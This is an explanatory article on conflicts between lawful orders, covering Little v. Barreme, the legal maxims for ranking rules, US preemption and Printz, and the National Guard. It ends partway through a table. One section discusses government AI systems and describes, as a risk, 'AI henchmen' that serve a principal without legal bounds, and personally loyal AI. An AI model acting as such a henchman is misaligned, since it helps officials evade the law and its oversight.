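# Conflicting orders from several lawful authorities

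## What is a conflict between lawful orders?

A conflict between lawful orders arises when two authorities, each with a legal right to direct the same official, give orders that nobody could carry out together. Legislatures, presidents, ministers and courts often direct the same public office at the same time, so such conflicts can arise in any government that divides power. *Little v. Barreme*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1804, is an early and well-documented example. A naval captain obeyed a presidential order that conflicted with an Act of Congress, and the courts made him pay damages.

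### The seizure of the Flying Fish

In the late 1790s the United States and France fought an undeclared war at sea, and Congress suspended trade between the two countries. The case report on Justia, an online library of American court decisions, reproduces the two texts sent to the navy's captains. Section 5 of the Act of 9 February 1799 allowed the President to have American ships stopped and examined on the high seas if there was reason to suspect them of trading with France. If a ship proved to be "bound or sailing to" a French port, the commander had to seize her. The Secretary of the Navy sent the captains a copy of the Act with a letter ordering them, on President John Adams's behalf, to treat section 5 as part of their instructions. He also told them to watch closely for American ships that used Danish or other foreign papers as cover and were "bound to or from French ports".

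Nothing in section 5 corresponded to the words "or from". Their purpose was obvious, since a navy that could stop only ships sailing to France would miss much of the trade. Chief Justice John Marshall later conceded that the executive's reading was "much better calculated to give it effect" than the literal one.

On 2 December 1799 Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the brig *Flying Fish* near Hispaniola. The brig had carried dry goods from the Danish island of St Thomas to Jérémie, a port under French rule, and was sailing home with coffee. Its master spoke English with an American accent and had worked for years on American ships, so Little had some reason to suspect the disguise that the Secretary had described. He sent the brig to the port of Boston as a prize.

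The brig turned out to be Danish, with a neutral cargo. The district judge returned ship and cargo to the owner but refused him damages, because Little had had probable cause for his suspicion. The circuit court reversed that refusal and awarded $8,504, because the brig had been sailing from a French port and Little could not lawfully have captured her even if she had been American. The Supreme Court agreed. Marshall noted that one clause of the Act provided for seizures inside the United States, while section 5 added a special power to seize ships on the high seas if they were sailing to French ports. He reasoned that Congress had thereby ruled out seizing any others at sea. He wrote that the President's instructions "cannot change the nature of the transaction", which would have been a plain trespass without them.

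That judgment came more than four years after the capture. Little had to choose while the brig was within reach, and letting her go would have meant disobeying a presidential command during hostilities, based on a reading of the statute that no court had yet adopted. Anyone who receives conflicting orders likewise has to act before any ruling on which order was valid, and there may never be one.

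Congress eventually had the Treasury pay Little's damages, interest and charges, through a private act of 17 January 1807 (printed in *Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*). Pfander and Hunt (2010), in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, found that Congress did this for officers fairly routinely before the Civil War, so the final cost of an honest mistake usually fell on the government. Still, Little waited seven years from the capture and had to petition Congress for the money as a favour.

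### Offices, authorities and principals

An office is a position that the law creates and gives powers and duties. The officeholder is the person who fills it at a given time, and the office outlasts that person. The distinction mattered in Little's case because the Act placed its duty on whoever commanded the vessel, while the courts awarded damages against George Little. By the time Congress paid, Thomas Jefferson was President and the order behind the case was two presidential terms old.

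The addressee is the official, agency or AI system that receives an order and must act on it. An authority is a person or body with a legal right to direct the addressee on some matter, and its competence is the range of matters on which it may lawfully do so. The dispute in 1804 was about whether the President's competence included ordering this kind of seizure once Congress had legislated on it. Nobody doubted that he could command a naval captain. An authority can give an order in the correct form to the right addressee and still exceed its competence, and the addressee may not be able to tell from the order itself.

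Economists and political scientists describe the same relationships in terms of principals and agents. An agent acts on behalf of a principal. EBSCO's *Principal–agent problem (agency dilemma)* gives the standard example of an employer and an employee, who may have different motives from the employer and act on them. Authority is a legal right, and a principal who has it may still not get what it wants. A conversation published by Executive Functions, a site about presidential power, recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a general about to become President, would sit at his desk and say "Do this, do that", and nothing would happen. In Truman's prediction, Eisenhower would have all the authority of the office but still be a weak principal.

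An agent can also have several principals who want different things, a situation that Bernheim and Whinston (1986) call common agency. Captain Little had at least two, Congress and the President.

In computing, "agent" has a newer meaning, which is software that takes actions as well as producing text. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for AI systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Such a system is normally an agent in the economist's sense too, because it works for someone, and it can have more than one principal. For example, a company that offers an AI agent to the public can give it secret standing instructions that conflict with what the user asks (*AI Agents and the Law*, 2025).

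### What it means for an AI to serve an office

Governments already use AI systems. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites an official inventory that listed 3,611 AI uses across the US executive branch as of 13 April 2026, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot. Whom these systems serve is therefore a practical question, though we can tell little from the count about how much any of them decides.

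O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect developers to optimise government AI systems for obedience to their principals, and ultimately to the president, unless the law requires otherwise. Careers, consciences and the prospect of prosecution under a later president sometimes lead human subordinates to resist, but software has none of these by default. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* raises a similar worry about "personally loyal AI systems", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that government AI should be loyal to the law and not to any particular official.

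An AI that serves an office partly addresses this worry. It takes orders from whoever lawfully holds the office, on matters within that office's authority, and stops taking orders from that person when they leave. For example, an AI that helps a minister run a licensing department would process licences as she directs but decline to write her campaign speeches. Once a successor takes over, it would no longer follow the former minister's orders.

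But the officeholder is rarely the only authority over an office. A legislature defines the office's powers and can change them, and a court can forbid a particular use of them. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether designers could make executive-branch AI comply automatically with court orders and with congressional subpoenas (legal demands for testimony or documents). Either design would give the AI a second source of orders, which could conflict with the president's. So an AI loyal to the office can face Little's problem more often than one loyal to a person, which would settle every such disagreement badly by siding with that person.

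A duty to obey the law doesn't always resolve the conflict either. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a law-following AI that would be loyal to its principals only within legal bounds and would refuse to act illegally for them, unlike what they call "AI henchmen", which are loyal without those bounds. The proposal gives a firm answer when one of two orders is clearly unlawful. But in Little's place, a law-following AI would have had to work out in December 1799 what the Supreme Court held in 1804. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the applicable law, reason about it and consult lawyers in hard cases. That would help, but even the best lawyers available to Little could only have told him which reading was more likely to win.

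Liability also works differently when the orders are addressed to an AI. The courts could make Little pay, and other captains could learn from his case. A companion piece to the proposal, published in Lawfare, notes that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment. Any deterrent therefore has to reach the people and organisations around the system. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that institutions can fit AI into a scheme for distributing responsibility, and that a design without such a scheme is negligent.

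### Four situations that look alike

Contradictory or troubling instructions reach an addressee in four forms.

A plainly illegal order: in South Korea in 2024, as Forethought recalls, several military commanders refused orders they received during a constitutional crisis.

A clash between orders is only apparent if the person who receives them can obey both. For example, if Little had met an American ship sailing to Jérémie, he could have obeyed both the Act and the letter by seizing it.

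Two lawful orders conflict when both are valid but the recipient cannot obey both. For example, a court orders an agency to hand over a file by Friday, and a minister with statutory power over the agency's files orders it to release nothing before the following Monday.

A disputed authority: two people each claim to be the lawful head of an agency, and each sends its staff instructions.

When the court and the minister disagree about the file, the agency faces a conflict between lawful orders. Both plainly hold their offices, neither order is improper on its face, and the agency cannot comply with both, however careful it is. A plainly illegal order creates no such conflict, because the addressee has no legal duty to carry it out. Other cases can be resolved: an apparent clash disappears on a careful reading, and when a post is disputed, one set of orders ceases to apply once someone establishes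 who holds it.

According to the Danish jurist Alf Ross, two rules conflict when they attach incompatible legal consequences to the same facts (Kasatkin, 2025, *Classifications of legal collisions in foreign theory of law*). This definition helps distinguish real conflicts from apparent ones. Some conflicts are necessary, because anyone bound by both rules can never follow one without breaking the other, while others are only possible and arise under certain facts.

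The Act and the Secretary's letter belong to the second kind. As Marshall read it, the Act permitted seizure at sea only of American ships sailing to French ports. Both texts required the seizure of a ship on her way to France, and neither required the seizure of an American ship sailing between two ports elsewhere. They conflicted only over a ship coming out of a French port, which the letter required a captain to seize and the Act did not allow him to. A captain could therefore have carried both documents for months without difficulty. An authority that checks its order against existing instructions may likewise miss a conflict because the facts that would reveal it have not yet occurred.

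### Why the line is hard to see in advance

It is harder to distinguish a conflict of orders from an illegal order. After 1804, one could argue that Little never faced two valid orders, because the letter had never given him power to make the seizure. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen took a similar position on law in general. In Kasatkin's summary, Kelsen saw law as a hierarchy of norms, each taking its validity from the one above, so a lower norm that fails the higher one's requirements is, other things being equal, invalid. On this view, the conflict disappears once a jurist has analysed the material properly. Ross, by contrast, treated the rules for choosing between norms as principles of interpretation that admit exceptions, and he pointed out that some bodies have no power to test a lower rule against a higher one.

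Little's situation was closer to the one Ross describes than to the one Kelsen describes. He could form an opinion about the letter's validity, but he could not make it binding on the President or on a court. To be useful to addressees, a definition must therefore depend on how the orders appear when the addressees must act. A conflict of orders exists when each order is *apparently* within its issuer's competence, even if a court later declares one of them void.

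Marshall's opinion contains a surprising amount of evidence that the order could have looked lawful to the captain in 1799. Marshall thought it "by no means clear" that the President would have lacked the power to order such seizures if Congress had not legislated. He also admitted that he had first been inclined to excuse an officer who obeyed, particularly a military one, until his fellow judges changed his mind. On the other side, the Secretary had sent the captains the Act itself, drawn their attention to section 5, and asked them to use sound and impartial judgment. A careful officer could have noticed that the Act lacked the words "or from" without knowing that Congress meant the omission as a prohibition. On balance, the order was unlawful but not plainly so, which is why it counts as a conflict of orders for the captain who received it.

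American law now gives more weight to what an official could have known. *Qualified Immunity and the Right to Petition* explains that, under qualified immunity, officials are liable for violating a constitutional right only if the right is "clearly established". Little's wrong was a trespass under a statute, so the doctrine does not fit his case exactly, but a similar test would probably have spared him liability. However, Pfander and Hunt note that courts today often avoid deciding whether the official's act was lawful, whereas the early courts decided that point and left reimbursement to Congress. An official may thus escape liability while the next one to receive the same pair of orders still does not know which to follow.

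Conflicts between lawful orders raise two separate problems. The first is the legal problem of which order prevails and who has the power to decide. Lawyers start with three priority rules: a higher-ranking law prevails over a lower one, a specific law over a general one, and a later law over an earlier one. They need an arbiter when these rules don't resolve the conflict. The second problem, studied in economics and political science, is how agents behave when several principals direct them. Agents may obey the principal who can hurt them most, play one off against another, or do as little as possible. A court can rule that an Act outranks a presidential letter, as Marshall's did, but that ruling doesn't determine how naval captains will behave once they have learned that obeying the President can cost them $8,504.

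## Which rule wins when two rules conflict?

Lawyers usually cite the three priority rules as Latin maxims: *lex superior* for rank, *lex specialis* for specificity and *lex posterior* for date. Courts apply them almost everywhere, although legislatures seldom enact them. Argentina's legislation includes only *lex superior*, as Guarinoni notes in *Después, mas alto y excepcional* (2001). The maxims are easy to apply when they all favour the same rule. When one rule is higher but older, or more specific but lower, judges also need to know which maxim takes priority.

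### How the three rules work

In Guarinoni's account, a lawyer who finds two rules in contradiction can interpret them so that they apply to different facts, and then neither has to be set aside. Alternatively, the lawyer can accept that the rules conflict and prefer one of them. The maxims are used only in this second case.

To apply *lex posterior*, a lawyer compares the rules' dates, which an official gazette normally supplies. Disputes over dates are rare, but one can arise when a legislature publishes a correction of misprints and someone argues that the statute now has a new date. To apply *lex superior*, the lawyer compares ranks, such as those of a constitution, a statute and a government decree. Rank can be harder to establish, for example between national and local authorities. Unlike these two comparisons, *lex specialis* depends on what the rules require, because the lawyer has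 to work out whether one rule covers a narrower class of cases and whether to treat it as an exception to the other.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *HCSC-Laundry v. United States* (1981) is a simple example of a specific rule prevailing over a general one. A cooperative that served hospitals claimed exemption from income tax under a statute's general exemption for charities. Another subsection of the statute listed the services that qualified a hospital cooperative for exemption. The Court held that the specific list governed, so a cooperative whose services were not on it could not use the general exemption.

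According to the Italian theorists Riccardo Guastini and Giovanni Battista Ratti, the maxims also differ in how they affect the losing rule. Mathieu Carpentier, a legal theorist at Toulouse, sets out their view in a chapter of *Die Reine Rechtslehre auf dem Prüfstand* (Jestaedt, Poscher and Kammerhofer, 2020), a volume on Hans Kelsen's theory of law.

| Maxim | What the lawyer compares | Which rule prevails | What happens to the other rule |
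|---|---|---|---|
| *Lex superior* | Rank | The higher | It is invalid, with effect from the start |
| *Lex posterior* | Date | The later | It loses force from then on, as if repealed |
| *Lex specialis* | Range of cases | The narrower | It stays in force but no longer covers the narrower rule's cases |

Carpentier disagrees, arguing that all three maxims only direct courts and officials not to apply the losing rule, which remains part of the law. His evidence includes the British doctrine of "implied repeal", under which a later statute overrides an earlier one that it contradicts. If Parliament then repeals the later statute, the earlier one applies again without anyone re-enacting it, which would be odd if it had ceased to exist. Similarly, many supreme courts cannot remove an unconstitutional statute and can only decline to apply it or tell lower courts not to.

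These facts favour Carpentier's account, and the difference matters to the official who receives the orders. An order that has been overridden but not cancelled can take effect again when the overriding order lapses. An official who still treated it as cancelled would then be disobeying it.

### Which maxims can apply to which overlap

Two rules conflict only in the cases that both cover. Alf Ross sorted conflicts into three types by how far the rules overlap, and Carpentier illustrates two of them with rules about vehicles in a park. These examples are easier to follow as orders to the park's gatekeeper, who has to open the gate or keep it shut, because a driver who is both forbidden and permitted to enter can comply with both rules by staying out.

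In a **total-total** conflict, two orders cover exactly the same cases. For example, one order tells the gatekeeper to turn away all vehicles and another tells him to admit all vehicles. Neither order is more specific, so he can prefer one only because it comes from a higher authority or was issued later.

In a **total-partial** conflict, one order covers every case the other covers, and more. For example, someone may be ordered to turn away all vehicles and also to admit ambulances on duty. *Lex specialis*, the principle that the more specific rule prevails, can apply here, and it gives the natural result that ambulances on duty are an exception. The rank and date of the orders may also matter.

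**Partial-partial.** Carpentier borrows a driving example for this type. Drivers must stop at a red light, and drivers in a military zone must not stop. The rules conflict only at a red light inside a military zone. Neither rule is more specific than the other, because there are red lights outside the zone and stretches of the zone without lights. Ross concluded that specificity could not help in such a case, which leaves rank and date.

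In practice, lawyers often treat one rule as more specific even when the two only partly overlap. Carpentier gives the example of one rule that imposes thirty years in prison on anyone who wilfully kills, and another that exempts offenders with a psychological disorder from punishment. Neither rule falls entirely within the other, because some killers have no disorder and some offenders with a disorder have committed only theft. Yet most lawyers would treat the exemption as the more specific rule. They may silently add a general rule that all criminals are to be punished and read the exemption as an exception to it. Or they may split the exemption into a separate rule for each crime, so that the one for murder is narrower than the rule against killing.

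The second technique doesn't settle which rule is narrower, because a lawyer could just as well split the rule against killing into one rule for killers with a disorder and one for killers without. Each side would then have a rule that covers exactly the same cases. The exemption looks special because everyone can see why a legislature would want it. That is a sensible judgment about purpose, but it doesn't follow from how the rules overlap.

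Captain Little's instructions in 1799 were a partial-partial conflict too. The prohibition that Marshall found in the Act conflicted with the Secretary's letter only over ships coming out of French ports. The prohibition alone covered ships sailing between two non-French ports, and the letter alone covered ships bound for France. Neither rule was therefore more specific, and the letter was the later of the two. The Supreme Court gave the Act priority, although only rank favoured it.

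Whether two rules conflict can also depend on reading the word "only" into one of them. Kelsen's example of a conflict was two rules that punished murder by death, one if the murderer was over 20 and the other if he was over 18. Carpentier replies that they don't conflict as written, since a court can execute a 19-year-old under the second rule without breaking the first. They conflict only if the first means that *only* murderers over 20 are to die. Marshall read "only" into section 5 of the Act. Someone who receives two orders and reads each literally can therefore miss a conflict that a court will later find.

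Two commands are harder to obey together than two prohibitions. If one authority orders a householder to paint the whole house white and another orders him to paint it blue, he must disobey one of them. If one forbids white and the other forbids blue, he can obey both by painting it pink.

### When the maxims disagree

The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio based his theory of the legal order on its unity, coherence and completeness. Cardoso explains in *O direito como sistema* (2011) that, on this approach, justice requires the criteria for resolving contradictions to be as objective as possible. Three maxims that can contradict one another don't yet meet that standard, so theorists have tried to rank them.

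When a higher, earlier rule conflicts with a lower, later one, the higher rule wins. This is about as settled as any answer in the field. Relac (2025), in *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?*, cites Bobbio for the usual view that a later statute never prevails over an earlier constitution. Guarinoni gives the example of a 1997 Argentine decree that let public transport companies pay court judgments against them in instalments. The courts struck it down because it violated the constitution's much older guarantee of equality. If date counted for more than rank, any later decree could amend the constitution.

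A higher-ranking rule wins only where somebody has the power to enforce its rank. Carpentier points out that some countries do not let judges review statutes against the constitution. Judges there have to apply a later statute even if it conflicts with the constitution, so in practice the later rule wins over the higher one.

When a higher, general rule conflicts with a lower, specific one, the higher rule again prevails. Guarinoni imagines a statute that makes all identity documents free and a decree, issued on the same day, that imposes a fee for identity cards. The statute prevails even though the decree is more specific. He presents this as the solution that jurists generally accept, and with good reason, because otherwise a government could undo any statute by decreeing enough specific exceptions to it.

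Jurists agree less on whether an earlier, specific rule prevails over a later, general one. Suppose a rule lets ambulances enter the park at all times, and the city later bans all vehicles from it. The city may have wanted to end the exception for ambulances, or it may have forgotten about it. Guarinoni reports that Ross and Bobbio both thought the specific rule sometimes prevailed in such cases and the later rule sometimes did.

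Guarinoni himself thinks that specificity always beats date. He argues that when a court applies the later, general rule, it has first decided that the earlier rule was not an exception, so only the dates are left to compare. In his strict order, rank comes first and specificity second, and the date matters only when the rules are equal on both.

This is tidy, but it only moves the uncertainty to an earlier step, as Guarinoni's own leading example shows. Argentina's code of civil procedure allowed appeals against every decision that fixed lawyers' fees. A later amendment excluded appeals against any decision in lawsuits below a certain value. Courts disagreed about whether a lawyer could appeal against a fee decision in a small lawsuit until the civil appeal court in Buenos Aires sat in full in 2000. The majority held that the earlier, special rule about fees survived the later, general one.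 The minority replied that the amendment made no exceptions. By Ross's classification this was a partial-partial overlap, since fee decisions also occur in large lawsuits and small lawsuits produce other kinds of decision, so the majority could have called either rule the special one. Ross and Bobbio's less tidy description therefore better fits the position of an official who must predict what a court will do.

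### Morton v. Mancari

American courts have a default rule for such conflicts, and the standard illustration is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 gave qualified Native Americans preference when the Bureau of Indian Affairs filled vacancies. Congress wanted the Bureau, whose largely white staff controlled much of tribal life, to be more accountable to the people it served. The share of Native Americans among its employees rose from 34% in 1934 to 57% in 1972. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1972 then required nearly all federal personnel decisions to be free from racial discrimination.

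In June 1972 the Bureau extended the preference from hiring to promotions. Non-Native employees in Albuquerque sued, and three district judges ruled that the 1972 Act had implicitly repealed the preference. They barred the Bureau from preferring anyone merely for being Native American, but a Supreme Court justice suspended that order during the appeal.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. The overlap was total-partial, because appointments in one bureau were a small part of the personnel decisions that the 1972 Act covered. The Court held that the older and more specific statute had survived as an exception. In *Radzanower v. Touche Ross* (1976), it restated the principle from *Mancari* that a general statute does not override a specific one, whichever came first, unless the legislature clearly wanted a different result. The Court had already called this principle "familiar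 law" in *Bulova Watch v. United States* (1961).

The justices in *Mancari* also looked for signs of what Congress had wanted in 1972, and found several. Congress had left in place older provisions that let tribes, and businesses near reservations, prefer Native American workers. Soon after the 1972 Act, it had created new preferences in programmes that trained teachers of Native American children. The Act also largely codified earlier executive orders against discrimination, and officials had long treated the preference as an exception to those orders.

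On the constitutional question, the Court also held that the preference was an employment criterion designed to promote self-government, not a racial preference. If that is right, a ban on racial discrimination may never have applied to it, and there may have been no conflict for *lex specialis* to resolve. The opinion thus contains both of Guarinoni's ways of dealing with a contradiction.

*Mancari* is good evidence that an earlier, specific statute can survive a later, general one, but weaker evidence that the maxim produces this result, because the signs of Congress's intention all favored the same outcome. *Radzanower* was a harder case. One statute governed where people could sue national banks, and the other governed where they could sue under the Securities Exchange Act. Each statute again covered cases the other did not, since plaintiffs also sue banks on other grounds and sue other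 defendants over securities. The Court nevertheless treated the banking statute as the specific one and applied it.

### Logic, law or after-the-fact justification?

If the maxims were laws of logic, an official could rely on them anywhere. In his early work, Kelsen came close to saying they were. Relac quotes him writing in 1914 that, of two contradictory norms in the same system, "only the later norm can be valid". Kelsen thought this followed from the unity of the legal system.

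Relac raises two objections to the view that *lex posterior* is a law of logic, and together they seem decisive. First, even if a legal system cannot contain contradictory norms, the later one need not prevail, because the system could always keep the earlier one instead. Second, the other two maxims regularly override *lex posterior*, and a law of logic could not be overridden.

Kelsen seems to have given up this claim about *lex posterior* in the 1920s, but for decades he still held that conflicts disappear under proper legal analysis, so that a "conflict of duties" was only a fact about someone's state of mind. Kraevsky (2025), in *Between holism and realism*, traces how he changed his view. From the early 1960s he wrote that two conflicting norms could both be valid, like two forces pulling on a point in opposite directions, and that one gave way only if the legal system contained a further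 norm, such as *lex posterior*, to resolve the conflict.

The late theory describes the addressee's problem much better, but it is weak on rank because Kelsen continued to deny that a valid statute could conflict with the constitution. He argued that a constitution tacitly authorises even statutes that violate its express terms, and that these remain valid until a court annuls them. Carpentier objects that such a constitution would permit everything. He prefers to admit that the conflict is real and to treat *lex superior* as one more contingent rule about which norm to apply. He can cite *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which Marshall argued that judges should handle an unconstitutional statute like any other conflict between two laws.

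The Argentine theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that *lex posterior* is necessary in a more modest sense. In their view, an authority that can change the law must be able to replace its earlier norms, so any system with such an authority already includes *lex posterior*. But a system could instead require the authority to repeal its earlier norms expressly. Relac describes a possible system in which a court that finds a conflict must ask the legislature to confirm that it meant to repeal the older norm.

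Actual legal systems support the view that the maxims are contingent. British courts refuse to let an ordinary later statute impliedly override an earlier one of constitutional importance. In criminal law, as Guarinoni notes, courts often apply the more lenient statute, regardless of which came later. Carpentier plausibly adds that every legal system will develop at least one such maxim, if only by custom, because judges cannot avoid conflicts, but which one it develops depends on that system's law.

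Guarinoni also suggests that lawyers often use the maxims as an ad hoc justification for a result they favour on other grounds, while presenting them as automatic. *Lex specialis* is most open to this criticism because lawyers decide whether a rule is an exception by asking what the legislature had in mind, as though it were one person with a consistent will and a perfect memory. Guarinoni calls this a myth, since the assembly that passed the later statute probably never thought about the earlier one.

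The criticism is right about many partial-partial overlaps, where either rule can be treated as the special one. It is less convincing about dates, or about a decree that contradicts a statute, since a judge who wanted the decree to win would have few arguments for it. A person subject to both rules can therefore rely on the maxims more when the answer depends on each rule's source and date than when it depends on which rule looks more specific.

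### What "higher" means

However, Guastini (2013), in *Lex superior*, distinguishes four ways in which one norm can rank above another.

A norm is *formally* higher than another if it regulates how the other is made, as constitutional rules on legislation do for statutes. It is *materially* higher if a third norm prohibits the other from contradicting it. It is *logically* higher if it refers to the other, as a definition refers to the rules that use the defined word. It is *axiologically* higher if interpreters consider it more important, as when judges put a constitutional principle above a detailed rule.

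One rule can outrank another in one sense but not in a different sense. In a country where an ordinary statute can amend the constitution, the constitution is formally higher than statutes because it sets out how the legislature passes them, but it isn't materially higher, since a statute may contradict it. Courts can also convert one kind of rank into another. Italy's Constitutional Court has held that even a constitutional amendment cannot change certain "supreme" principles. Guastini objects that the judges rank these principles by their own values and then treat the ranking as if the constitution had set it. Tonkov, in *Types of normative hierarchies*, warns that people who want to justify a particular norm can manipulate these hierarchies.

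Guastini argues that *lex superior*, the maxim that the higher norm wins, is an empty tautology, and that it would be more accurate to call the norm that wins "higher". The maxim concerns material rank, which lawyers can discover only by finding a norm that stops one source from contradicting another, or that lets a court set aside a source that does. Once they have found that norm, they already know which rule prevails.

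This may be too severe, because the maxim at least reminds people to look for such a norm. But the advice behind it is useful. Someone with two conflicting orders should look for a rule about which authority may override the other, and an organisation chart may not show it. Federal supremacy in the United States and the primacy of European Union law are such rules.

### Do the maxims work for individual orders?

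Legal theorists developed the maxims mainly for general rules, while officials often receive orders about a single case. Kelsen regarded individual commands, such as court judgments, as norms too. His example, in Kraevsky's summary, is a pair of judgments, one granting a claim and the other rejecting it. Kelsen would have let the enforcing official choose which to carry out, and he expected the other to lose its validity over time because nobody acted on it. This describes what may happen, but it leaves the decision to the person with the least authority to make it. Kraevsky notes that Kelsen did not examine other individual norms in detail, so we have to work out separately how far each maxim applies to individual commands.

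*Lex posterior*, the rule that a later law overrides an earlier one, also works well for orders when both come from the same person. If a manager tells a clerk to send a letter and an hour later tells her not to, the manager has changed his mind, and his power to give orders includes the power to withdraw them. For the same reason, following the later of two conflicting instructions from the same user is a sensible default for an AI system.

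One important exception concerns earlier rules about how later ones must be made. Guastini discusses a legislature that lays down a procedure for passing statutes and then passes a statute on tenancy by some other procedure. He argues that the new statute breaks the procedural one but does not repeal it, because the two deal with different subjects. In the same way, a minister may instruct her staff to act on payment orders only if she has signed them, and later telephone to order a payment. The call doesn't cancel the instruction, which she may have given precisely to protect herself against hasty calls or impostors. She can withdraw the instruction, but only in a way that it allows.

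The date of an order matters much less when the conflicting orders come from different authorities. If a court gives an order on Monday and a minister contradicts it on Tuesday, the minister's order does not show that the court has changed its mind. A rule that favoured the latest order would also encourage each authority to keep repeating its own.

*Lex specialis* has a similar limit. It treats the rules as the work of a single author with a consistent will, which is accurate when one superior has issued both a general instruction and a specific one. An employee told to "answer every letter within a week" and then to "leave this one until I return" can reasonably assume that the manager intended an exception. With two authorities, specificity may be an accident of wording, and a court's authority should not depend on that. In the earlier example of the court and the minister, the court's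 order concerns one file and the minister's concerns all the agency's files, so *lex specialis* favours the court. If the minister had named the file, both orders would have covered the same case and neither would have been more specific.

The most common conflict in a bureaucracy is probably between a specific order from a direct superior and a general policy from someone higher up. Suppose a ministry requires inspectors to publish every report within thirty days, and a section head orders an inspector to hold back the report on one school. An order about a single case is always more specific than a policy, so if the more specific instruction prevailed, every section head could suspend any policy whenever it was inconvenient. Guarinoni found that rank takes priority over specificity when statutes conflict, and this priority is even more necessary for individual orders.

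It doesn't follow that the inspector should publish. The policy may let section heads grant exceptions, in which case the order applies the policy and there is no conflict. The section head may have obtained permission without the inspector knowing. Or a statute may give section heads the final decision on individual reports to prevent ministers from interfering, so that the minister outranks the section head in general but not on this matter. In each case the inspector should ask, as Guastini does, whether a norm stops the section head from contradicting the policy. In a well-run ministry the inspector can usually find out, because both orders come from one chain of command and someone at the top can say which should prevail. A court and a minister have no common superior, so *lex superior* applies only if the constitution or a statute already ranks their orders.

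## What if the orders come from different governments?

In a federation, two governments rule the same people, so the constitution has to settle whose law prevails. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the United States Constitution makes the Constitution, treaties and valid federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. The clause is an enacted form of *lex superior*, but it only ranks laws. A state officer who receives an order from a federal official also has to know whether that official has the authority to command him, and federal officials often don't.

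### How federal law displaces state law

In the United States, federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. A court first asks whether the Constitution gives Congress power over the subject, because an invalid statute cannot displace state law. It then looks for *express* preemption, a clause in which Congress has forbidden state law on some matter. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this clause stopped states from applying their own guidelines to airfare advertisements.

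If Congress wrote no such clause, or wrote one that doesn't cover the state law in question, the court asks whether preemption is *implied*. Congress may have regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room, even for rules that agree with its own. For example, in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break the federal rules on registering foreign nationals.

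Implied preemption also covers conflicts between the two laws. The clearest kind is impossibility, which the Court illustrated with a hypothetical in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963). If federal law forbade growers to sell avocados with more than 7% oil, and California excluded avocados with less than 8%, no avocado could satisfy both. Under the actual rules, Florida's growers could meet California's minimum by leaving the fruit on the tree longer, so the Court found no impossibility.

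Federal law also preempts a state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Arizona had made it a crime for unauthorised immigrants to look for work. Congress had deliberately chosen to punish employers and not to impose criminal penalties on these workers. An immigrant could have obeyed both laws by not looking for work, but the Court held that Arizona had upset the balance Congress chose. A state official therefore can't assume that a state law is safe to enforce just because people can obey both it and the federal law.

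### Why a sheriff can refuse a federal order

Preemption overrides a state rule, but it doesn't let the federal government put state officials to work. The Supreme Court set that limit in a case about handgun sales. The Brady Act of 1993 required background checks on people buying handguns from dealers. Until a national computer system was ready, Congress gave the task to the chief law enforcement officer of each locality, who had five business days to make a reasonable effort to find out whether the sale would be legal. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued.

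In *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress may not command state officers to administer or enforce a federal regulatory programme, however small the task. Otherwise, he argued, members of Congress could take credit for solving a problem while the states paid for the solution and took the blame for its defects. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the founders had expected the new government to use state officers, and that forbidding this would only enlarge the federal bureaucracy. Justice Stephen Breyer added that in Switzerland, Germany and the European Union the member governments carry out much of the central law, and that people there believe this protects local autonomy. Scalia thought such comparisons useless for interpreting the American constitution.

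*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule from commands to prohibitions. A 1992 federal statute forbade states to authorise sports betting, and New Jersey repealed its own ban for casinos and racetracks. Seven justices held that Congress can no more forbid a state legislature to pass a law than order it to pass one. The main dissent, by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, was about whether the rest of the statute should have survived. Under Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion, a federal provision preempts state law only if Congress had the power to enact it and it regulates private people. State officers must respect any right or duty it gives a private person, but a provision that only regulates how states govern doesn't bind them.

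A sheriff who runs a county jail can apply this test when federal immigration officers ask him to hold a prisoner past the release date. A federal appeals court held in *Galarza v. Szalczyk* (2014) that such a "detainer" can only be a request, because a command would conflict with *Printz*. If state law forbids him to hold the prisoner, he obeys state law, and the Supremacy Clause doesn't help the federal officers because they have given no order that binds him. But if a federal judge finds that conditions in the jail violate the Constitution and orders him to change them, he must comply even if his governor objects, because the Constitution binds state officers directly.

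Congress can still pay states to cooperate, and state officers can volunteer. So a message from a federal official may be an offer, a request or a binding order, and the recipient can't tell which from the letterhead.

### One soldier, two commanders

The National Guard, the part-time military force that each state maintains, is the main exception, because the Constitution lets the federal government take command of it. The Guard is the modern form of the state militias, which Congress can call into federal service "to execute the Laws of the Union, suppress Insurrections and repel Invasions", as the Ninth Circuit explains in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). Congress has delegated part of this power to the President by statute, but he commands the militias only once they are in federal service. A guardsman can serve in three legal positions, two of them named after the parts of the federal code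 that govern them.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Does the ban on soldiers enforcing civilian law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | No |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | No |
| Title 10 | President | Federal government | Yes, on the usual view |

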